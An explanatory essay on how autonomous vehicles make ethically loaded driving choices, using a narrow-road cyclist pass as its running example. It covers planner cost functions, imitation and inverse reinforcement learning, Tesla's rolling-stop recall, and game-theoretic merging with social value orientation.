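# Ethical and value-based frameworks for autonomous-vehicle decision-making

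## How an autonomous vehicle chooses what to do

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather and other circumstances in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo opened its service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025 inside a fixed boundary and expanded the area as it collected driving data (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Within the domain, no human driver decides what to do in difficult cases, so the software must decide, even in cases its developers did not anticipate.

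The ethics of autonomous-vehicle decision-making concerns what a vehicle should do. Much of the early debate focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to sacrifice when someone must die. Ordinary driving raises ethical questions far more often, for example when a vehicle comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated an automated vehicle behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road. The road has two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and a 30 km/h limit. Nothing is coming the other way, but the centre marking forbids overtaking. They adapted the case from a real one, in which a Tesla running driver-assistance software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver overtook illegally. The person at the wheel of the Tesla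 could take over, but a driverless car has to decide for itself whether to pass, and how closely.

### From sensors to a planned path

In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez call the modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs makes the decision. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data, and a localisation program works out where the car is on its map. A perception program identifies objects in the data, such as a cyclist twenty metres ahead who is moving slowly near the edge of the road. A prediction program forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. A planning program then produces a path for the car, and a control program converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

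Most of the explicit trade-offs occur in the planning step, but the earlier steps matter too. A narrow gap looks harmless if the forecast assumes the cyclist will hold a perfectly straight line, but not if it allows for a swerve round a pothole.

The planner produces a trajectory, which is a planned path with a position and speed for each moment over the next few seconds. *RACP* (2024) presents a planner of a common type. It first generates many candidate trajectories for manoeuvres such as holding speed, accelerating, yielding, changing lane or "nudging" sideways. It then discards every candidate that the car cannot physically perform or that would hit something. These are hard constraints, meaning conditions a trajectory must meet regardless of its score. Finally, it scores the remaining candidates with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and picks the one with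 the lowest number.

*Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) shows what such a formula looks like. The planner compares the car's position at each time step (at 0.1 seconds, say) with the predicted position of every obstacle at the same instant, and throws out any trajectory with an overlap. For the rest it computes

$$C = k_{lat} C_{lat} + k_{lon} C_{lon} + k_{obs} s_{obs}$$

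The first two terms add up the sideways and forward costs of the motion, such as jerk (how suddenly the acceleration changes), and the third penalises closeness to obstacles. Someone has to choose each weight *k*. Both *RACP* and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), which describes an open-source planner called FrenetiX, call the cost function "user-defined". The method finds the trajectory with the lowest total cost, but it does not determine what the cost function should penalise.

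An invented example shows how much depends on that. The cyclist takes up the outer 0.9 metres of the lane, and the car is 1.9 metres wide. If the car stays inside its lane, it passes with a gap of 0.7 metres. Leaving a gap of 1.5 metres puts it 0.8 metres over the line. If it follows the cyclist at 5 km/h, it covers about 56 metres less in eight seconds than it would at 30 km/h. The cost function adds 10 points for each metre the gap falls short of 1.5 metres, while the penalties per metre over the line and per metre of progress lost are varied.

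| Candidate | Gap shortfall | Over the line | Progress lost | Cost (line 5, progress 0.2) | Cost (line 15, progress 0.2) | Cost (line 15, progress 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wide pass | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Follow | 0 | 0 | 56 m | 11 | 11 | 6 |

The car chooses the wide pass under the first set of weights, the close pass under the second and following under the third. If the centre line becomes a hard constraint, the wide pass is ruled out, and with progress weighted at 0.2, the car passes the cyclist with a gap of only 70 centimetres. The rule is meant to protect oncoming traffic, but here there is none, and the rule puts the cyclist in more danger. A hard minimum gap would prevent the close pass but leave following as the only option. Over 500 metres, following the cyclist would delay the passenger by five minutes, which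 the calculation doesn't count because it covers only eight seconds.

Published simulations show similar effects. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that meets an obstacle blocking its lane. With the lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car braked to a stop and stayed there, creating a bigger obstacle for the traffic behind. They then made the boundaries soft constraints, which normally hold but can be broken, at a very high penalty, when no trajectory satisfies every constraint. When the penalty for crossing the centre line was low, as in a passing zone, the car went round the obstacle. More elaborate planners reduce the dilemma slightly. The planner in *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues, 2021) minimises intrusion into the next lane and lets the car abandon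 the pass if an oncoming vehicle appears.

Suryana and colleagues scored four options for a car behind a cyclist: passing with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. They scored each from the standpoints of a policymaker who cares about lane rules, a driver who cares about time, and a cyclist who wants room and dislikes having a car close behind for long. With equal weights, the small-gap pass ranked first and staying behind ranked last. This ranking is weak evidence about how to pass cyclists, because it depends on how steeply the researchers made each score fall with distance and time. The more robust finding is that small changes in the weights abruptly changed which option ranked first, though the researchers do not say which weights are right.

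### Where an end-to-end network keeps its trade-offs

Many newer systems use an end-to-end network, which maps sensor data to a trajectory or steering commands, instead of a planner with a formula that an outsider could read. Engineers train the whole network for the final driving behaviour. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many such networks keep recognisable internal parts, including safety filters, so the contrast with the pipeline is partly one of degree.

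Training usually has two stages. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, formulate this as minimising the average discrepancy between the network's output and what the expert driver did. The network learns a passing distance from the recordings, without anyone setting one. In the second stage, engineers refine the network, often by reinforcement learning. They score its driving with a reward, which again includes weights, and adjust the network to raise its score.

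One widely used reward is the score of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula:

$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC stands for causing no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. TTC checks for imminent projected collisions, EP measures progress along the route, and C checks comfort. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero on either multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while the added terms can be traded off against each other. Like the planner, the score applies hard conditions first and then a weighted sum. No term measures the gap to a cyclist. Passing at 0.7 metres avoids contact just as passing at 1.5 metres does, and no collision is projected in either case if the car and the bicycle stay on parallel lines.

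A designer can add the missing term. *Apollo World* (2026), a project on building simulated driving worlds, includes a penalty for leaving too little clearance. Omitting a term can have large effects. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compared driving networks before and after reward training. In one family of models, the NAVSIM score rose, but a comfort measure that the reward left out, the consistency between one plan and the next, fell from above 85 to 27.50 and 21.45. Another model lost only 1.85 points on that measure, so such a large drop is avoidable.

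According to *PlanWAM*, the benchmark's second version gives the AV full marks on any term for which the recorded human driver scored zero in the same scene. If the human scored zero for crossing the line to get round the cyclist, a network that does the same loses nothing on that term. This sensibly avoids marking a car down for steering round a parked van, but it also makes human conduct the standard for that scene, through a scoring rule that few passengers or cyclists will ever hear about.

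The trade-off between goals can sometimes be adjusted after training. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in simulation on a weighted sum of reward terms for things like collisions, leaving the road and comfort. They varied the weights at random and gave them to the policy as an input, so the same policy drives cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights someone chooses.

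### Why the gap is an ethical matter

Although almost every pass ends with nobody hurt, the choice of gap is an ethical one because it moves risk and delay from some people to others. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected if one occurs.

Suppose the road bends, so that an oncoming car could appear, and that in a million close passes, two cars hit the cyclist. Each collision does 60 points of harm, for a total of 120, all to cyclists. In a million wide passes, harm to cyclists falls to 30 points, but one car collides head-on with another, which does 90 points of harm, split evenly between the occupants of the two vehicles. The total is 120 points either way, but passing wide shifts most of the harm from cyclists to vehicle occupants, and those in the oncoming car had no part in the decision.

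Similarly, staying behind the cyclist lowers the danger but delays the passenger and anyone stuck behind. Himmelreich (2018), in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, observes that any car moving faster than walking pace can hit a child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere. He also notes that "algorithms become policy", because a software setting governs every car that runs it, unlike the habits of one driver who passes cyclists too closely.

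### Describing conduct and prescribing it

A behavioural model describes, predicts or reproduces how road users act, but does not prescribe how they should act. Examples are the program that forecasts the cyclist's path and a network that has only learned to imitate drivers. Game-theoretic models also take what people want as given, represent it as payoffs, and calculate each party's best move from those payoffs.

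Such a model might correctly show that most drivers leave a metre. Concluding that the AV should leave a metre requires the further premise that those drivers are behaving acceptably. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) separated these questions by asking experts both what an AV behind a cyclist will do and what it should do. Several predicted that the human driver would take over and overtake, one reasoning that the driver would want to reach work on time. That explains the manoeuvre but doesn't justify it. Another said overtaking would be acceptable if the opposite lane were empty, a reason the cyclist could examine and dispute. Only one said explicitly that the AV should follow the cyclist.

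Moral philosophy offers several kinds of further premise. Consequentialism judges an act by its outcomes, and Gerdes and Thornton treat the cost function, a formula of harms and benefits that the vehicle minimises, as its direct counterpart in engineering. A consequentialist who only adds up harm would be indifferent between the close and wide passes on the bend, since both come to 120.

Deontology holds that some duties bind regardless of the overall consequences. In an AV's software, such a duty corresponds to a hard constraint, a rule the vehicle may not break. Designers must still decide whether the duty that applies near a cyclist is to stay in the lane or to keep a safe distance. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes argues that, because drivers owe others a duty of care, an AV may not avoid a bicycle by swerving out of its lane into a car that was obeying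 the law.

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an act by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind it. A cyclist has a strong objection to a principle that lets cars brush past to save ten seconds. A passenger's objection to crawling behind the cyclist for five minutes is weaker, but it still counts, and it grows the longer the delay lasts.

The maximin principle is to choose the option whose worst outcome for anyone is least bad. John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue about the basic institutions of a society, and writers on AVs have since applied it to single traffic decisions. When applied to risk on the bend, it favours the wide pass, which exposes the cyclist to 30 points of risk and each car's occupants to 45, over the close pass, which exposes the cyclist to 120. The car would probably never pass the bicycle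 if the principle were applied to the worst conceivable outcome regardless of its probability.

None of these theories supplies a value for $k_{obs}$. A behavioural model can supply one, but no reason to accept it. The frameworks in the following sections try to close that gap, and four questions test how far each of them gets:

1. Which human conduct is worth copying? Recordings contain patient drivers and drivers who brush past at 70 centimetres.
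2. How much should each road user's safety and time count? Someone has to set the cyclist's risk against the passenger's five minutes and the danger to an oncoming car.
3. What should the AV do where data are thin or rules conflict, as when the centre line and a safe gap cannot both hold? *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* notes that people presume a human driver has the common sense to behave ethically in a new situation, and that AVs probably should not enjoy the same presumption.
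4. How can anyone justify the choice to the people it affects, including a cyclist who never agreed to share the road with the software?

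## What learning from human drivers leaves out

Engineers can avoid choosing many of a planner's weights by having the AV learn from human drivers. Companies have recorded large amounts of human driving, which show how people dealt with cyclists, merges and stop signs. Engineers have two main ways to turn these recordings into a driving policy, a function that takes in a situation and returns an action. Behaviour cloning copies what drivers did, while inverse reinforcement learning infers what they were trying to achieve.

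### Behaviour cloning

The training data consists of pairs of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The state describes the scene at one moment, including the lane, the car's speed and the cyclist ahead. The action is what the driver did with the steering and the pedals. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study led by researchers at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The logs recorded the car's movements but not the driver's actions, so the researchers calculated the steering and acceleration that would have taken the car from each recorded state to the next.

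For each recorded state, the network assigns a probability to every action open to it. Training adjusts the network so that the action the driver really took becomes as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ is the set of recordings and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The loss is the negative of this quantity. It is zero if the policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. After training, the policy receives live states on the road and uses the probabilities it has learned to choose actions.

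On the narrow road from the previous section, suppose 75 of 100 recorded drivers pass the cyclist closely and 25 cross the line to pass wide. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the close pass a probability of 0.75. If the car then always takes the most probable action, it never makes the wide pass that a quarter of the drivers chose. The loss also measures only how far the car's action departs from the recorded one. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories can be equally far from the human one even though one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason.

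### Inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. The method treats recorded driving as the product of a hidden reward, a score that the driver was trying to raise, and works backwards to that score. In the widely used maximum-entropy version, engineers describe each trajectory $\tau$ by a list of features $f(\tau)$, such as metres over the line. They assume that drivers choose a trajectory exponentially more often the higher it scores, and look for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded trajectories $\tau_i$ most probable:

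$$P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{\,\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\,\theta\cdot f(\tau')}}, \qquad \max_\theta \sum_i \log P_\theta(\tau_i)$$

With the weights in hand, they train a policy to maximise the reward $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$.

On the narrow road, the close pass falls 0.8 metres short of a safe gap and the wide pass goes 0.8 metres over the line. Drivers chose the close pass three times as often as the wide one. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so the close pass must score about 1.1 points more. The penalty for a metre over the line must therefore be about 1.4 points larger than the penalty for a metre of missing gap. Penalties of 1.4 and 0 fit these recordings as well as penalties of 11.4 and 10. Recordings of other situations narrow the range, but in general many different rewards fit the same driving.

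Learning the weights from driving data does not fully solve the problem of how to set them, because the resulting number reflects how much drivers disliked crossing the line compared with crowding a cyclist. The cyclist's own view of the gap affects the number only as far as the drivers cared about it.

### Why copies fail on the road

Some failures of imitation are technical, meaning the AV does something no competent driver would do. The best known is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the car meets when it drives itself. For example, a car running a cloned policy may drift a few centimetres from the centre of the lane. The human drivers were seldom in that position, so the network's next action is slightly worse, and the drift grows. Yang and colleagues describe how the car can end up outside the drivable area because the recordings contain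 few examples of recovery.

Causal confusion is a different fault, in which the network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it. A stationary car, for example, is usually still stationary a tenth of a second later. A network that receives the car's speed may therefore learn to predict that a stationary car will stay still, pay little attention to the traffic light, and fail to set off when the light turns green. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a release of an open driving model, lists the closely related "copycat problem", in which a policy repeats recent motion, as one of two key challenges in training. In an example from *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a published network called Diffusion Planner loses nearly ten percentage points in simulation when it receives extra information about the car's own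 motion.

Near-crashes are also rare in recordings, so the network has few examples to learn from where mistakes matter most. Lu and colleagues built their 2022 experiment around this. They trained a classifier to estimate how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if a planner drove it again, and used its scores to pick out the hardest scenes. Then they combined cloning with reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a reward $R$:

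$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The second term is the cloning objective from above, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle and for getting too close to the road edge or crossing it.

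The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a ten-second segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. In "closed-loop imitation", the policy drives in the simulator during training but is still rewarded only for driving like a human.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
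|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's headline figure, a 38% reduction in failures, compares the combined method with closed-loop imitation on the hardest scenes. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often and drove farther than the combined method. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the title suggests, that an explicit penalty for crashing helps most where examples are scarce. The other road users in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so some collisions occurred that a real driver would have avoided.

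The reward did not cover traffic rules, so the policy could learn them only from the recordings. In a small sample of failures, 40 from each method, Lu and colleagues found seven lane-encroachment collisions for the combined method and none for closed-loop imitation. They attribute a small number of failures to the lack of a reward for following the rules.

Canevaro and colleagues, a team led from Mercedes-Benz, show how much better training can improve a driving model without giving it new goals. They tested a small network on scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city driving, with surrounding traffic that could react. With behaviour cloning, the network scored 32 out of 100. With practice in a simulator and a reward for staying near the recorded driver's position and speed, it scored 87. The only other constraint was that an episode ended with a penalty if the car hit something,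 left the road or strayed too far from the human's path. A form of inverse reinforcement learning reached 59 with the same network and was unstable at this scale.

This is good evidence that many of imitation's technical problems can be fixed. But the repaired network is rewarded for matching the recorded driver. If that driver did 45 in a 40 zone, a car that keeps to 40 scores lower than one that also does 45.

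### What a perfect copy would reproduce

Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, measured driving habits in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using 321,945 trips by 2,468 drivers. In free-flowing traffic, average speeds were very close to the posted limits on local roads but well above them on highways. An autonomous vehicle that copied these drivers perfectly would therefore break the speed limit on highways.

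A clone would also follow too closely. In a smaller set of camera-equipped cars, three-quarters of drivers kept an average highway gap of 1.6 seconds or less to the car in front, while Britain's Highway Code advises at least two seconds. If most drivers turn across a pedestrian who is waiting to step off the kerb, a clone learns to turn too, and an inferred reward gives the pedestrian's wait a low weight. Both methods have worked correctly, but the recordings contain evidence only of what drivers wanted, not of what they owed the pedestrian.

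Training only on good drivers, or deleting the bad moments from the data, is sensible and can remove a lot of plain lawbreaking. But someone still has to decide which moments are bad, and therefore what the vehicle should copy. For example, deleting every clip of a driver crossing the centre line would remove the passes that leave more room and keep the close ones.

Some human driving habits are arguably worth keeping. Huang and colleagues worry that an AV that obeys the speed limit will drive much more slowly than the traffic around it, especially on highways with low limits. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that drivers often follow social norms rather than legal ones, and that this makes them predictable to each other. An AV that waits exactly three seconds at every stop sign leaves other drivers wondering why it doesn't move. Wang,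 Wang and colleagues state that they are not claiming AVs should break traffic rules.

A habit can be common for reasons that have little to do with safety, though. Marcel Moran, a planning researcher, argues in Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* that American drivers expect no ticket until they exceed the limit by more than ten miles per hour, and have come to treat that margin as the proper speed. If he is right, a network trained on their driving partly learns the habits of the traffic police. (Other road users may expect a habit without approving of it, a distinction that matters in the later section on stakeholders' expectations.)

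### The rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla deliberately copied a common human driving habit when it released a "rolling stop" function to users testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) driver-assistance software. The function let the car pass through an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour without first coming to a complete stop.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions that all had to be met for the car to roll. The user had to have switched the function on, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, near the junction. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of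 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided on January 20 to disable the function, and recalled 53,822 cars through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues".

Tesla described a designed function with its own setting, and nothing in the filing suggests that a network learned the habit from recordings. The case therefore isn't an example of behaviour cloning going wrong, but it does show that a human habit can remain objectionable after engineers have removed its most careless forms.

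In his reply, Musk judges the function by its outcomes. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser class reinforcement learning as control by outcomes and imitation as control by prescribed behaviour. They think stopping at a stop sign belongs under prescribed behaviour, because the rule is easy to state in advance and easy to check. Under a reward that penalises only collisions, a car would incur no penalty for rolling through a stop sign without hitting anything. The stronger objection is that the function's conditions cover only the pedestrians and cyclists the car has detected, while a full stop also gives some protection to those it has missed.

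Similar complaints about Tesla's software continued. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 cars because the software could misbehave at junctions, such as by failing to stop completely, and didn't always follow speed limits. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three video links as the petitioner's evidence and no crashes, and the allegation is so far unproven.

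### Where newer systems get their standards

Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it used to depend heavily on recordings of manual driving but has now logged far more driverless miles. It trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate model called the Critic informs the rewards and penalties. When the Critic flags poor driving on real roads, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains on those. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic looks for problems with safety, legality and comfort, and that a separate layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

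A legal check addresses the rolling stop, since it can reject a manoeuvre however many people perform it. It doesn't help much with the cyclist, because a close pass and a wide pass may each break a different rule. Neither post explains how the Critic trades off a cyclist's clearance against a passenger's time.

Other developers use a similar sequence. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes refining an existing end-to-end driving model by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator, which returns the predicted next state and a reward. *PerlAD* (2026) also trains against simulated reactions, partly to overcome causal confusion. Yang and colleagues note that such refinement often includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, frequently the one produced by imitation. The penalty keeps training stable and preserves what the network has already learned, but it also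 keeps human habit as the default in situations the reward does not cover.

DriveDPO, a method in their survey, trains on pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. It ranks them by combining similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so that the network learns to avoid driving that looks human but is unsafe. This filters out some unsafe imitation, but only the kinds that the safety rules cover.

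A few systems do without human trajectories. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) reports a driving policy that learned by reinforcement learning in interactive worlds built from real traffic logs. With an added search step while driving, it averaged 93.57 on nuPlan and beat the recorded human drivers on all three test sets. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained agents entirely on synthetic data by having them drive among copies of themselves, and the agents came close to the best benchmark results. These results show that AVs can drive well without copying people, although "better than the human" here means a higher score under the benchmark's formula. Engineers who stop taking their standards from human drivers have to write those standards into the reward. A later section covers attempts to include ethical objectives in the reward.

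### Whether good imitation is enough

Some researchers are more optimistic about imitation. In *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, Németh (2023) describes a kind of Turing test in which Cascetta and colleagues asked passengers to tell human driving from driving by a partly automated car. In most cases, the passengers couldn't. Németh reports the conclusion that if a car can imitate human driving style, the long-debated ethical questions may matter less.

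For much ordinary driving, this is plausible. How gently to brake or how early to move over for a merge is mostly a matter of style, and a car that does these things as people do is comfortable to ride in and easy for others to predict. On Ann Arbor's local roads, even copying people's speed would do little harm. A defender could go further and argue that society already tolerates the way people drive, so an AV that drives no worse introduces no new wrong.

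I don't think that last step works, though, and Németh himself doesn't accept it either.

He objects that human-like driving concerns style, not the decision itself. From a theological viewpoint, he adds that reproducing human corruption in machines can lead to unethical decisions. Society tolerates much speeding because policing every driver is expensive and people are inattentive, but neither reason applies to software that can read the speed limit and keep to it.

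The passenger test is also poorly suited to finding these faults. A passenger who is used to rolling stops will find them natural, and the test leaves out the cyclist whom the car passes at 70 centimetres. A copied habit also becomes policy, in Himmelreich's sense, for the whole fleet.

Emergencies are an even harder case for the optimistic view, because a recording of one mostly shows a reflex. When a child runs into the road, a driver at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres each second before reacting, then brakes or swerves with no time to consider who is in the next lane. People excuse that driver because hardly anyone could have done better. That excuse doesn't apply to the developers of a car that copies the swerve, because they had months to think about the case. The driver might regret the swerve afterwards, so the recording is weak evidence of the driver's own values, let alone of what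 the car should do.

A defender of imitation can fairly reply that such cases are rare and that better driving makes them rarer. The experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this, since a simple penalty for crashing reduced failures in the hardest scenes without anyone having to decide whose safety matters more. But imitation alone did not produce that improvement, and the penalty measured only distance, not how badly a collision would hurt anyone. If every available path led to a collision, the penalty would give the car no reason to hit a parked van rather than a cyclist.

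## What game-theoretic models leave out

Lu and colleagues trained their policy among simulated cars that replayed recorded movements whatever the policy did, but real drivers react. When an AV edges towards a gap, the driver behind the gap may brake or close it, depending partly on how firmly the AV moves. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other in this way, and researchers use it to model merges, junctions and pedestrian crossings.

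### A merge as a game

Suppose an AV on a slip road needs to merge into a lane where a human driver is approaching. The AV and the driver are the players. The AV can merge now or wait, and the driver can make room or hold speed. Each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that player. The invented payoffs below count seconds gained or lost, with a collision set at minus 100 for each player.

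| | Driver makes room | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| AV merges | AV +3, driver −5 | AV −100, driver −100 |
| AV waits | AV 0, driver −1 | AV 0, driver 0 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the AV merges, the driver's best response is to make room, since losing five seconds is better than crashing. If the AV waits, the driver's best response is to hold speed. The AV's best response is to merge if the driver makes room and to wait otherwise.

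In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, give the standard definition, which in compact form is

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } s_i$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ is that player's equilibrium action, and $s_{-i}^*$ represents the other players' equilibrium actions. The merge has two such equilibria. In one, the AV merges and the driver makes room. In the other, the AV waits and the driver holds speed.

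In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move first and a follower responds. If the AV leads, it can count on the driver to make room, so it merges and gains three seconds. If the driver leads by visibly holding speed, the AV waits. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so only the order of moves determines who loses time.

### A car that plans around its effect on drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the AV the leader's role. They objected that cars which treat other drivers as moving obstacles become defensive and hard to read. Their car first predicts how a driver would respond to each plan it might follow, then picks the plan with the best result for itself:

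$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(x_0,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

$R_R$ is the car's reward, $x_0$ is the current positions and speeds, $u_R$ is the car's plan, and $u_H^*$ is the driver's predicted best response to that plan. Predicting this response also requires a reward for the driver, which the researchers inferred from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.

Ten licensed drivers encountered the autonomous car in a simple driving simulator. In the control condition, the researchers rewarded the car for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the experimental condition, they also rewarded it for affecting the driver in a particular way. When rewarded for slowing the driver down, the car merged in front and drivers braked. When rewarded for changing the driver's position on the road, it blocked two lanes and drivers moved over. At a junction, it backed up slightly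 and more drivers went first. All three effects were statistically significant, although the drivers did not match the model's predictions exactly and each test involved only one driver.

The driver's reward affects the car's plan only through $u_H^*$, the car's prediction of what the driver will do. Nothing in the formula counts the driver's loss against the plan, so the same calculation produces both the courtesy at the junction and the cutting in. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, remark that such a car can learn to manipulate drivers by cutting them off or blocking them, though it may also leave space to signal that they can go.

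A later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), also has the car probe drivers, for instance by inching into a junction to see how the other person reacts. This worked better than passive observation. Human drivers also do this, and Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. That is a good reason to let a car influence people, but it doesn't settle which influences are acceptable. A designer who wanted the driver's delay to count could add it to $R_R$, but would have to decide how much weight to give it.

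### Estimating how much drivers care about each other

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, took a measure from psychology that expresses exactly this weight. Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle that states how much someone weighs another's payoff against their own:

$$\text{utility} = \cos(\varphi)\times \text{own payoff} + \sin(\varphi)\times \text{other's payoff}$$

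A person at 0 degrees is egoistic and counts only their own payoff. At 45 degrees, they are prosocial and count their own and the other person's payoffs equally. At 90 degrees, they are altruistic and count only the other person's payoff. Around minus 45 degrees, they are competitive and value getting ahead of the other person.

An AV can't ask a driver for this angle, so the researchers estimated it from movement. They learned what drivers generally want from recorded traffic, predicted the path a driver would take at each of several candidate angles, and kept the angle whose prediction came closest to the real path. The AV then solved for a Nash equilibrium, which gave it both a plan and a forecast of everyone else's. They preferred this to a leader-follower game because in much traffic nobody is clearly the leader. (Arrival order does settle it at a four-way stop.)

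The forecasts were tested on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. Treating the merge as a game between egoists reduced the error in predicted position by 5% compared with a baseline that assumed other cars would keep to their lanes. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced the error by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers were also estimated to be more competitive than the others.

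The improvement is good evidence that SVO helps predict driving, but it is less clear whether the angle measures a driver's values. In the merge that the researchers describe in most detail, the driver in the lane looks egoistic at first, becomes more prosocial within a few seconds while dropping back, and turns egoistic again once the other car has merged. Because the angle changes so quickly, it seems to reflect the manoeuvre more than the driver's values.

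### Choosing the AV's own angle

The AV needs an angle too. Take the merge again, with the AV leading. Merging gains the AV three seconds and costs the other driver five, while waiting changes nothing. The AV's utility from merging is therefore

$$3\cos\varphi - 5\sin\varphi$$

and its utility from waiting is zero. Merging wins when $\tan\varphi < 3/5$, which means an angle below about 31 degrees. At 0 degrees, merging is worth 3 and the AV goes. At 45 degrees, it is worth about −1.4 and the AV waits.

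The game can be solved for any social value orientation (SVO) angle, but solving it doesn't show which angle is right. The algorithm that Schwarting and colleagues published includes the step "Choose AV SVO". They suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also that the user could set the angle, or that it could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge. If the passenger sets it, the person who stands to gain three seconds decides how much the other driver's five seconds count. If the AV takes its angle from human drivers who merge competitively, it reproduces their habits, as a policy trained to imitate them would.

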